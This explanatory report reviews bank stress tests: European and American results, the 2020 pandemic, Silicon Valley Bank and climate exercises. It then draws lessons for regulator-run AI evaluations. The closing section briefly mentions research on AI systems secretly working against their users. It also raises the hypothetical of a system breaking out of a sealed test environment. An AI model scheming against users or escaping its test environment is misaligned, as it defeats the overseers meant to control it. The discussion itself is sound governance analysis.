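These findings look much worse than the American ones, but the circumstances were different. European banks had to meet their target within months, during a debt crisis. Many were shrinking at the same time, so a company that lost one lender had trouble finding another. American banks mostly faced annual tests during a recovery. The form of the demand also mattered, because a bank can meet a higher ratio by refusing loans but can't meet a target in dollars or euros that way. For this reason, Mosk recommends telling banks how much capital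 to raise, as the 2009 US test did. The criticism of the 2011 exercise therefore applies mainly to sudden demands for a higher ratio.

### Do the tests predict trouble?

More capital helps most if it goes to the banks that will need it. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, compares official tests with a simple benchmark that uses only public data. The benchmark assumes that the stock market falls by 40% in six months and uses past share prices to estimate how much of its market value each bank would lose. After that loss, a European bank needs equity worth at least 5.5% of its debt and equity combined. The figure for American banks is 8%, because different accounting rules make their balance sheets look smaller.

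For example, Bank A owes 840 billion and its shares are worth 50 billion today. If the shares lost half their value, it would have 25 billion of equity. It would need 5.5% of its combined debt and equity of 865 billion, or 47.6 billion, so it would be 22.6 billion short.

The table shows the two European tests, for those banks that were listed on a stock exchange:

| Test | Official shortfall, € billion | Shortfall in the market benchmark, € billion |
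|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.2 | 796 |
| 2011 | 1.2 | 886 |

The size of this gap proves little, since the benchmark is deliberately harsh and bank share prices were already low. The rankings are more informative. In the 2011 test, banks' average risk weights after stress had no significant relationship to their riskiness according to the market. Dexia was among the safest banks by its risk weights and among the riskiest by the benchmark, and it needed a rescue three months after the test. The risk weights were also unrelated to how much banks' share prices moved in the six months after the test.

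The official tests estimated losses better than they estimated capital needs. An earlier version of *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* reported that projected losses tracked actual ones well, and that the error came in when supervisors used risk weights to work out how much capital a bank needed. When the researchers measured shortfalls against total assets instead, the official rankings came close to the market's. This supports using a leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted one. Acharya and his co-authors argue against replacing supervisors with share prices, because banks would then have to raise the most capital in the middle of a panic. They add that the market benchmark can't explain why a bank is weak.

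Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, checked the loss estimates directly. The adverse scenario almost never happens, so they worked out what losses the banks' projections implied for the economic conditions that did occur. For example, a bank might project loan losses of 0.5% if the economy grows by 2%, and 1.1% if it shrinks by 1%. Each extra point of growth then lowers the loss rate by 0.2 points, so growth of 1% implies losses of 0.7%. They estimated such relationships from the 2014 test, using inflation and unemployment as well as growth, and compared the implied losses with what banks reported for 2014 and 2015.

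The 2014 test predicted losses fairly well. The banks' baseline projections alone explained 29% of the variation in reported loss rates, and adding the researchers' estimates raised this to 58%. The estimates weren't biased in favour of large or government-owned banks. The 2011 test did much worse, because its baseline was too optimistic and its projections were little help in predicting how losses would depart from that baseline. One would expect this difference if the ECB's closer checks in 2014 led banks to make more honest projections.

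Even in 2014, banks in countries with weak banking systems, most clearly Italy, tended to lose more than their projections implied. The scenarios for those countries weren't any milder, so banks and supervisors must have been lenient when they estimated the losses.

The study doesn't show how the test would have performed in a deep recession, because growth in 2014 and 2015 was close to the baseline. It also excluded 32 banks that were restructuring after receiving state support. The projections worked for typical losses but missed the extreme ones that make banks fail. One bank in the sample set aside provisions worth 25% of its loans in a single year, while the highest loss rate the model predicted for any bank was about 5%.

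### The banks held in 2020, with a great deal of help

The pandemic brought the first severe recession since annual testing began. American unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, well above the 10% in that year's scenario. Companies drew heavily on their bank credit lines, but no large bank failed. The combined CET1 ratio of the large banks in the test rose from about 12% at the end of 2019 to about 13% a year later.

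The banks could not have come through so easily without government support. Congress approved a package worth about $2.2 trillion in March 2020 and more money later. Households received cheques and extra unemployment benefits, many small companies received loans they never had to repay, and borrowers could postpone mortgage payments. The Federal Reserve bought huge quantities of bonds. House prices rose, whereas in the scenario they fell sharply. As in 2009, the unemployment figure was a poor predictor of the banks' losses.

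An extra analysis that the Federal Reserve published in June 2020 gives some idea of how banks might have fared without the stimulus cheques and extra benefits, whose effects it left out. It considered three paths for the pandemic, with unemployment peaking at between 15.6% and 19.5%. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12% to between 9.5% and 7.7%. Most banks still had plenty of capital, but several came close to their minimum in the harsher cases. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's own models, which nobody had tried on a pandemic, but they suggest that the capital built up since 2009 would have kept most large banks solvent.

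Besides relying on that capital, the Federal Reserve stopped large banks from buying back their shares in the third quarter of 2020 and capped their dividends. These limits are part of the reason the banks' capital ratios rose.

### Why the test would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. They deposited large sums during 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were very low. Rates then rose quickly. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and had scheduled another $100 billion of withdrawals for the morning after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

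Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test because it grew faster than the rules brought it into testing. Its assets rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It would have faced annual tests under the old $50 billion threshold, but the looser rules of 2018 and 2019 raised the threshold to $100 billion and gave newly included banks time to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, and its first test would have been in 2024. Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed within two months of Silicon Valley Bank, were not subject to the test because the Federal Reserve tests bank holding companies and neither bank had one.

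An earlier test would probably have made the bank look safer than it was. The 2022 scenario was a typical recession, with short-term interest rates near zero and long-term rates falling. Take a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and cost 100 when market rates were also 1.5%:

| Market interest rate | Value of the bond |
|---|---|
| Falls to 0.75% | 107 |
| Stays at 1.5% | 100 |
| Rises to 4% | 80 |

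In the scenario, a bank full of such bonds would have gained. In reality, rates rose to 4% in 2022.

Even a scenario with rising rates might not have been enough. Banks record bonds they intend to keep until maturity at roughly what they paid, so a fall in the market price doesn't reduce their capital. The rules also let banks in Silicon Valley Bank's category ignore price falls on most of their other bonds when calculating their capital ratios. At the end of 2022, the bonds Silicon Valley Bank planned to keep until maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, and its total equity was about $16 billion. Its reported CET1 ratio was still about 12%, the same as Bank A's.

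If depositors had stayed, Silicon Valley Bank could have avoided that $15 billion loss by holding its bonds until the government repaid them in full, though it would have had years of poor income. It had to sell because they left. As with Dexia, a test that assumed stable funding couldn't have shown how quickly that funding might disappear. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of its customers knew each other and shared the same investors. A liquidity test would have been more relevant, though few assume that a bank could lose a quarter of its deposits in a day.

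Scenarios with rising interest rates and expensive deposits, like the exploratory ones the Federal Reserve has run since, would have more closely resembled the danger banks faced. Cook wants the Federal Reserve to use such scenarios regularly in supervision, but not to set capital requirements.

Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month after years of scandals and losses. It was much larger than Silicon Valley Bank, and supervisors had tested it many times. Its American arm had stayed above the minimum in the Federal Reserve's test in June 2022, and the group reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of that year. But clients had pulled out more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, and withdrawals sped up again in March. On 19 March 2023 UBS agreed to buy it for 3 billion francs in a rescue arranged by the Swiss government and backed with government guarantees.

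## What have climate exercises without a pass mark achieved?

Climate exercises have mainly revealed how little banks know about their own exposure to climate change. They also produced very rough loss estimates. In Britain, the highest estimate of losses on a given company was on average about ten times the lowest. Supervisors in Britain, the euro area and the United States said in advance that the results wouldn't affect capital requirements, and the results weren't good enough to set them.

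### Why supervisors chose to explore

Climate change can cost a bank money in two ways. Physical risk comes from the climate itself, including sudden events such as hurricanes and slow changes such as rising seas. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels. For example, a carbon tax could bankrupt a steelmaker that owes the bank money.

Climate risks build up over decades, far longer than an ordinary stress test covers. No modern economy has experienced 3°C of warming or cut its net emissions to zero, so there is no historical data to fit a model to. Banks also lacked basic facts about their customers, such as where companies had their factories or how much energy a mortgaged house used. A supervisor who set capital requirements on this basis would have had trouble defending them.

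### How warming and carbon prices become bank losses

Most of these exercises use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that was founded in 2017 and now has 147 members. Its modellers start with an assumption about policy, such as net zero emissions by 2050. A model of the climate, energy and land use then calculates the carbon price needed to cut emissions accordingly. A damage function estimates how much the remaining warming would reduce output, and a model of the world economy turns the carbon price and the damage into paths for variables such as growth, inflation and unemployment.

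The carbon price stands for every policy that makes emissions more expensive. In the Bank of England's exercise, it rises from about $30 a tonne in 2020 to almost $900 in 2050 if governments act early, but has to exceed $1,000 if they wait until 2030.

Suppose a cement company emits 100,000 tonnes a year and makes a profit of $20 million after paying $30 a tonne. At $900 a tonne, its carbon bill would rise from $3 million to $90 million. To avoid a loss, it would have to cut emissions or raise prices enough to cover more than three-quarters of the increase. The scenario doesn't determine whether it could do that, which matters more to its bank than the carbon price itself.

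The three exercises differed a good deal in design:

| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | May 2022 | July 2022 | May 2024 |
| Banks that made projections | 7, plus insurers | 41 | 6 |
| Horizon | 30 years | 1, 3 and 30 years | 1 and 10 years |
| Recession in the scenarios? | In one of three | No | No |
| Main loss figure | £110 billion | €70 billion | No total |

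### The Bank of England's 2021 exercise

The Bank of England gave banks and insurers three scenarios. In the first, governments act early and warming is 1.8°C in 2050. In the second, they act ten years later and more abruptly, which causes a short recession and pushes British unemployment to 8.5%. In the third, they do nothing more, and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050. Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought it forward so that the damage would fall within the exercise's 30 years.

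The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) reports that banks lost the most in the scenario where climate action came late. Their loan loss rates more than doubled, adding about £110 billion of losses. About 40% of that came in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9 billion a year, compared with less than £4 billion a year if the losses had been spread evenly over 30 years. Across all the scenarios, climate losses reduced banks' and insurers' annual profits by an average of 10–15%. The Bank of England concluded that firms could bear the cost of the transition without much effect on their capital.

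About a fifth of the banks' largest corporate exposures were to companies that had also borrowed from another bank in the exercise, so staff could check how far the banks agreed. For each shared company, they applied the highest loss rate any bank had projected to all of the company's lenders, then did the same with the lowest. In the late action scenario, losses on these companies ranged from 0.22 to 2.27 times what the banks had submitted. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, since two banks can make different kinds of loans to the same company, but banks also disagreed about whether the company would manage to cut its emissions.

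The weaker models tended to project lower losses. Most firms relied on outside vendors' models, and the insurers who adapted them to fit the scenario projected much higher losses than those who didn't. Staff thought the increase in British insurance losses under the third scenario could be up to four times what insurers had submitted. Correcting for gaps in the banks' modelling could raise their corporate loss rates in that scenario by 40%.

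The exercise was more informative about what firms would do. Insurers expected that, with no further climate action, about 7% of the British households they covered would lose their insurance because it was unaffordable or unavailable. Banks planned to lend less against the homes most exposed to flooding. Homeowners could therefore lose their insurance and then be unable to remortgage, a problem that neither banks nor insurers would have seen clearly from their own balance sheets alone.

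### The ECB's 2022 test

The ECB tested 104 banks, according to Mazars' *Results of the ECB 2022 climate risk stress test*. All answered questions about their methods, but only the 41 more advanced banks projected losses. These 41 faced three 30-year scenarios, as well as a sudden rise in carbon prices over three years, a drought with a heatwave, and a flood.

The 41 banks projected total losses of about €70 billion across the three-year scenario and the two weather scenarios. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) says this "significantly understates the actual risk". The scenarios didn't include an economic downturn, the banks' models were rudimentary, and supervisors hadn't adjusted the results. The projections also covered only about a third of the banks' exposures. Projected losses in the following year's EU-wide recession test were about seven times as large, though that test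 covered more banks and a much wider range of exposures.

Even with the sudden rise in carbon prices, EU output grew by 7.4% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 10.5% in the baseline. In the 30-year scenarios, European output grew by 65% by 2050 with an orderly transition and by 57% with no new climate policy, a scenario the ECB called a "hot house world". The economy was about 5% smaller in the second case, which is a surprisingly small loss.

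The findings about the banks were more reliable. About 60% had no well-integrated way to stress test climate risk. Only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog. Many banks' projected default rates hardly changed under the climate shocks, and banks reported different emissions for the same company because they used different estimates.

The ECB also found that the average bank earned more than 60% of its corporate interest income from the 22 industries that emit the most greenhouse gas. These industries include construction, property and retail, so the figure mostly reflects how much of the economy depends on fossil fuels. The risk to a bank depends on which companies in those industries can adapt.

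### Six American banks and a hurricane

The Federal Reserve ran its pilot climate exercise in 2023 with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. For physical risk, the banks estimated what a severe hurricane in the Northeast would do to their property loans, then chose a second disaster in another region that would hurt them more than most. The harsher versions assumed damage so severe that it had only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any one year.

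Most banks subtracted the uninsured damage to each property from its value and put the result into their existing loan models. Suppose a borrower owes 70 on a home worth 100, and a storm does 40 of damage. If insurance covers 30, the home is worth 90 and the loan is 78% of its value. Without insurance, the home is worth 60 and the loan is 117% of its value, so the borrower may have little reason to keep paying. The Federal Reserve had banks run the harshest version both with and without insurance.

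According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024), the banks used different storms. Some picked a hurricane from thousands of simulated ones, some averaged the damage from several, and others moved the path of a historical storm so that it crossed areas where they had many loans. Most didn't know enough about the buildings, so they used regional or national averages from a vendor. They couldn't properly check the vendors' models, because these were secret and there was little past data to test them on.

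The transition part of the exercise compared two ten-year paths, one under current policies and one toward net zero by 2050. Carbon prices rose steeply on the net zero path, but the effect on the banks' loans was limited overall because the economy stayed healthy. Most of the banks told the Federal Reserve that they didn't regard either path as a stress scenario.

### Were the losses too small to believe?

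The obvious criticism is that supervisors left out a recession, which is what usually makes banks fail. A flood during a recession, when borrowers have already lost their jobs, would do more damage than the same flood in a good year. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, objects that the NGFS assumes damage will be smooth and gradual, although climate scientists regard 3°C of warming as catastrophic. The NGFS acknowledges that its long-term damage estimates omit sea-level rise and tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly or irreversibly.

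Supervisors can reply that some of their assumptions exaggerated the losses. The Bank of England assumed that balance sheets would stay as they were at the end of 2020 for 30 years. In practice, a bank can choose not to renew a five-year loan to a coal mine, and an insurer can change its prices every year. The Bank's late action scenario also did include a recession, and banks still expected to cope.

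Later European work addressed the criticism more directly. In November 2024 the ECB and other EU authorities published an analysis of the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55% by 2030. They concluded that transition risk alone was unlikely to threaten the financial system, but that losses would be much larger if transition risk coincided with a wider economic shock. In 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which cover three to five years and combine climate shocks with financial ones. The consultancy iason (2026) notes that the NGFS calls them a work in progress.

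### Is climate change a bank supervisor's business?

Other critics thought supervisors shouldn't do this work at all. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2023 that climate change didn't pose a serious risk to large American banks and needed no special treatment. The concern is that a supervisor who keeps asking about loans to oil companies will discourage such loans, and so make climate policy without a vote.

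The Federal Reserve tried to answer this criticism in its report on the pilot, where it said that it neither prohibits nor discourages lending to any type of customer. The Bank of England said that cutting emissions was a job for governments and that capital requirements were the wrong tool for it. Both can fairly say that a supervisor should care about anything that could make a bank insolvent. But the critics have some grounds for concern, because banks in the British exercise planned to reduce lending to oil, gas and mining companies in all three scenarios. They were mostly following plans they already had, and the Bank of England warned that cutting off finance too quickly could hurt the economy.

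The critics prevailed in the United States, where the Federal Reserve left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, saying that the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. That October, American regulators withdrew their climate guidance for large banks, saying that existing rules already required banks to manage all material risks.

### The retracted study

In November 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage function from a study that Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature* that year. The change raised the estimated loss at 3°C of warming by the end of the century from 7–14% of world output to around 30%, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on damage functions.

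In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. One showed that the results changed considerably without a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The other argued that the researchers had understated the uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to share the same weather, booms and slumps, so ten regions hit by one drought provide less evidence than ten separate droughts. The researchers broadly agreed with the critics, and *Nature* retracted the study on 3 December. The Potsdam Institute (PIK, 2025) told the website Retraction Watch that the corrections were too substantial to make in the original article. The researchers' revised estimate, which has yet to pass peer review, is a loss of 17% by mid-century, with a range of 6% to 31%.

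The NGFS left the scenarios in use and told users to bear the retraction in mind. NGFS (2025) explains that the retraction doesn't affect the short-term scenarios, the separate estimates for sudden disasters or most results that cover only transition risk. The British and European exercises used an earlier generation of scenarios, and the American pilot took place before the retracted study came out, so their results don't depend on that study.

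Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, criticised the NGFS for not correcting the damage function immediately. In an earlier post, *Too Big to Fail*, he quoted a critic who asked why the NGFS had relied on one paper when another study had tried 800 plausible damage functions and found results ranging from large gains to large losses. The EDHEC Climate Institute replies in *Climate economics isn’t broken* that a dispute about the size of the damage doesn't remove the threat. Both points are fair, and together they support using a range of damage estimates. The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific committee. It promised new long-term scenarios by the end of 2026 but had not published them by late October.

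The American pilot has a related problem. Four of its six disaster shocks used a very high emissions path, SSP5-8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), published in April, set out the next generation of scenarios for climate research. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes the paper's conclusion that emissions that high "have become implausible". The implausibility matters less for a hurricane in 2050 than for one in 2100, because the paths differ most late in the century.

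### What changes when nothing depends on the result

The retraction would have done far more harm if the scenarios had set capital requirements. Suppose a supervisor had required Bank A to hold capital in proportion to estimated climate damage, and an estimated loss of 14% of output had meant holding 2 billion. Raising the estimate to 30% would have increased the requirement to about 4.3 billion. A year later, the supervisor would have had to defend that figure with a retracted study, probably in court.

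Banks could also be more open about what they didn't know, because a bank that admitted it didn't know how its borrowers' buildings were built didn't have to hold more capital. The Federal Reserve let banks use models that nobody had fully validated, which it could hardly have done in a test that set capital requirements. It could also ask what would happen if all insurance disappeared without having to argue that this was likely.

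But a bank also faced no penalty for submitting a careless estimate. The ECB checked the projections less strictly than in its normal tests and published only combined results, so investors couldn't identify a bank whose loan models barely reacted to a drought. Banks have limited reason to spend money on better models when there is no penalty for poor ones.

Supervisors can influence banks without using capital, as Kok and his co-authors found for the 2016 European test. The ECB may have had a similar effect with the climate test, because it gave every bank its own assessment and used the findings in its regular supervision.

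No one knows whether the exercises made any bank safer. The Bank of England and the ECB both say their exercises spurred banks to improve, but neither compares those banks with banks that didn't take part. Comparing the 41 banks that projected losses for the ECB with the other 63 wouldn't settle the question, because the ECB picked the 41 for already being more advanced.

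## What does bank stress testing suggest for regulator-run tests of AI systems?

Bank stress testing suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on AI developers' own results, should keep some test questions secret and should decide in advance what happens to a system that does badly. It is much less useful for deciding how severe a test should be or what result is good enough. Bank supervisors have an agreed measure, the capital ratio, and past crises to compare it with, but AI regulators have neither.

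Few authors have compared the two kinds of test in detail. Comparisons below that cite no source are inferences from the record of bank stress tests.

### Who tests AI systems now?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators usually give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others for bad behaviour, such as lying. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, run such tests themselves before deciding whether to release a system.

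Governments test some of these systems too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased systems. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could see what the systems could do. All five major American developers take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but participation is voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work.

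The European Commission has more power. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, evaluate models itself and fine developers. Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers, but the White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September six companies signed an accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

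Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can complain publicly if Anthropic removes too much.

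OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that their terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

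### Who compares AI tests with bank tests?

Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the parallel was imperfect. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades.

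Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a much fuller system for AI that developers use internally, often before they release it. It adapts six parts of the post-2008 banking rules, including capital buffers, stricter treatment of the largest firms and plans for winding a firm down. In place of risk-weighted assets, Mehta would use

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

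Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into building the system. Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. Suppose a system has 100 units of compute and an autonomy of 0.8. If only a small team uses it, its reach might be 0.1 and its score 8. If the developer then connects it to many other systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score becomes 40. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, for example by isolating the system from networks or paying for more independent audits.

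Microsoft asked experts on eight fields what testing in those fields could teach AI. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes from the bank case that tests can be more useful for learning about risk than for triggering enforcement. That describes Europe's tests better than the American ones, whose results normally set a legally binding capital buffer.

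Other proposals apply stress testing to AI within finance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes testing what happens when many firms' AI models respond to the same market signal, and imposing extra capital requirements on firms with very similar models. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Australia's financial regulator has similar plans, according to UA.News' *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests* (2026). Both regulators will test whether financial firms can cope with trouble caused by AI, rather than test the AI systems themselves. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) describes a possible British scheme that comes closer to testing the systems, in which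 general-purpose models would face a common test so that each bank wouldn't have to assess the same model separately.

### Who should run the test?

European banks appear to have adjusted their models to keep projected losses down, and AI developers have a similar reason to choose easy tests. But a regulator that uses only its own test depends heavily on that test being right. In *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*, Til Schuermann, who helped design the American regime, criticised it for putting "all of its stress-testing capital eggs" into one basket. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build models and run their tests at the same time. An AI developer could run a standard set of tests, and the regulator could repeat some of them and add its own. A large gap between the two sets of results would be worth investigating even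 if nobody knew which was right.

An outside tester can still have a conflict of interest if the company being tested pays it. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage bonds paid rating agencies to grade them, and the agencies gave high grades to many bonds that later defaulted. Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A levy on developers, paid to a regulator that picks the evaluators, would remove much of this conflict.

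Governments have conflicts of interest too. In Europe's early tests, national supervisors went easy on their own banks, partly because a bad result could have cost their governments money. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may also be tempted to go easy on them. CAISI's duties include both testing the industry's products and acting as its main contact in government. In November, officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Mehta also worries about the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. He suggests legal limits on how officials use the data, and an oversight board that includes both developers and the public.

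### How much should the tester be able to see?

Europe's 2014 asset quality review found that banks had overstated their assets, which is a good reason to check a firm's records before testing it. An AI regulator could first check that the system it tests is the one customers will use, that the developer's incident records are complete, and that the test questions weren't in the training data.

Bank supervisors can demand this kind of access, whereas most AI evaluators have to negotiate it. Mehta's proposal would reflect the difference by counting

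testing hours × independence of the tester × level of access.

His illustrative weights for access run from 0.2, for someone who can only send questions to the system and read its answers, to 1 for someone who can examine its internal workings. The table assumes an independence weight of 0.5 for the developer's own staff and 1 for outsiders:

| Tester | Hours worked | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|
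| Developer's staff with full access | 1,000 | 500 |
| Outsiders who can only ask questions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Outsiders with full access | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With these weights, independent testers with poor access count for less than the developer's own staff. The weights are placeholders, but access still matters, so a government that announces it has tested a system should also say what its testers could examine.

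Employees also need to be able to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whichever account is correct, a legal right to speak to a regulator would protect employees better than a contract that the company helped to write.

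Access also lets evaluators question what a company tells them. The best evidence from bank stress tests in favor of embedded evaluators is probably the effect of supervisors' questions in the 2016 European test, though those supervisors had legal authority over the banks. Scrutiny seemed to work only at banks that already managed risk well. Voluntary evaluation of AI developers may have a similar weakness, since careless developers are the least likely to volunteer.

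### Should every developer face the same test?

A common test makes results easier to compare. It can also reveal weaknesses that developers share, such as a trick that gets past several companies' safeguards. Mehta argues that only a central body would be well placed to notice shared weaknesses, because each developer sees mainly its own systems.

But using the same scenario for every firm can miss a risk peculiar to one of them, as the US scenario would have missed Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates. Scenarios also tend to stay the same for too long. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the core structure of the Federal Reserve's scenarios had changed little in ten years, and Tarullo (2024), a former Federal Reserve governor, said the test had become routine and predictable. Unchanging scenarios would be a bigger problem for AI, because new systems can do things that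 nobody thought to test for a year earlier.

A reverse test, which starts from a failure, would help with both problems. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that such tests suit AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. A regulator could ask each developer how its system would be most likely to cause a particular kind of harm. As with banks, evaluators would have to know the system well enough to spot a far-fetched answer.

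If every developer prepares for the same test, they may all miss the risks that it misses. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* raises this concern about banks that imitate the Federal Reserve's models, and argues that reduced disclosure has made this imitation harder to monitor. The danger could be greater with AI, because developers may already use similar designs, training data and tests.

### Which parts should stay secret?

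The case for keeping test details secret is stronger for AI than for banks. A bank that has seen the supervisor's model still has to buy hedges or change its loans to take advantage of it. An AI system can learn the answers if the test questions end up in its training data, even by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, and said that leading systems had been trained on some of the test's problems. A high score on the test could therefore partly reflect memorized answers.

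In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that systems often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Outsiders might never find such mistakes in a secret test. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method, the scoring rules and sample questions, but keep the actual questions secret until the regulator has finished using them. Independent reviewers could check the secret questions in the meantime.

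AI developers would have much the same claim to fair treatment as banks if a test result could block a product. They should at least know what the test measures and be able to appeal a result to someone other than the official who made the decision. Neither protection requires giving them the questions in advance.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its framework for testing hacking ability in August. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can't judge whether such a test is fair or demanding when its rules are secret as well as its questions.

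### Should the results be public?

Publishing a bad result is less dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank, because a developer has no depositors who can all demand their money back. Customers may leave, but that alone shouldn't make the system more harmful. Publication also puts pressure on the regulator, who would have to explain why a system with a bad result was still on sale.

If evaluators find a way around a system's safeguards, though, publishing full details before the developer has fixed the problem could help criminals. The regulator could publish the result and the general kind of weakness, then release more once the danger has passed.

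Publishing test results may also do less good for AI than it does for banking. Investors can price a bank's debt according to its risk, but Mehta notes that no market continuously reprices an AI developer's risk. Much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it, so its customers may not care enough to switch to another system.

A long run of good results on an AI test would be hard to interpret. When all 32 banks passed the 2026 US test, American Banker's *Stress testing the stress tests* compared them to a class in which every student gets an A. Either the banks are strong or the test is too easy, and the published results don't show which. An AI regulator could include some tasks that it knows older systems fail, to check that the test can still detect a problem.

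### What should happen to a system that fails?

When a bad result has automatic consequences, supervisors find it harder to ignore, but banks also have a strong motive to attack or game the test. In the climate exercises, which had none, banks were more open about how little they knew.

AI testing seems closer to the stage climate testing has reached. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI said in a July 2025 report that research on whether AI systems secretly work against their users often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Researchers in the field replied that extreme examples can still reveal real dangers. Both may be right, but anecdotes are a poor basis for legal limits.

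A regulator could therefore begin with exploratory tests and attach automatic consequences only to measures that prove reliable. Some events are serious enough to act on without a precise measure. For example, if a system breaks out of a sealed test environment, the regulator could require the developer to stop using it until outside evaluators understand why.

Supervisors also need a remedy they are willing to use, like the public money behind the 2009 test. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Judge argues that regulators hesitate to reveal bad news without a way to limit the damage.

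A developer can respond to a failed test fairly easily before release, by delaying the AI system, restricting what it can do or continuing to sell the previous version. The developer loses money, but nobody depends on the new system yet. Once hospitals and banks rely on it, a regulator might be as reluctant to withdraw it as European supervisors were to fail a large bank. This is a good reason to test before release, and to make developers plan how customers would cope without the system. Mehta proposes similar plans, based on the "living wills" that explain how to close a failing bank.

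### Where does the comparison break down?

Bank stress tests measure capital, which also absorbs a bank's losses. AI tests measure nothing that could absorb the harm a system causes. A system with a compute-at-risk score of 40 isn't five times as likely to cause harm as one with a score of 8, and no number of testing hours can make up for a disaster. Money could compensate some victims, but it couldn't bring back people killed by a biological weapon.

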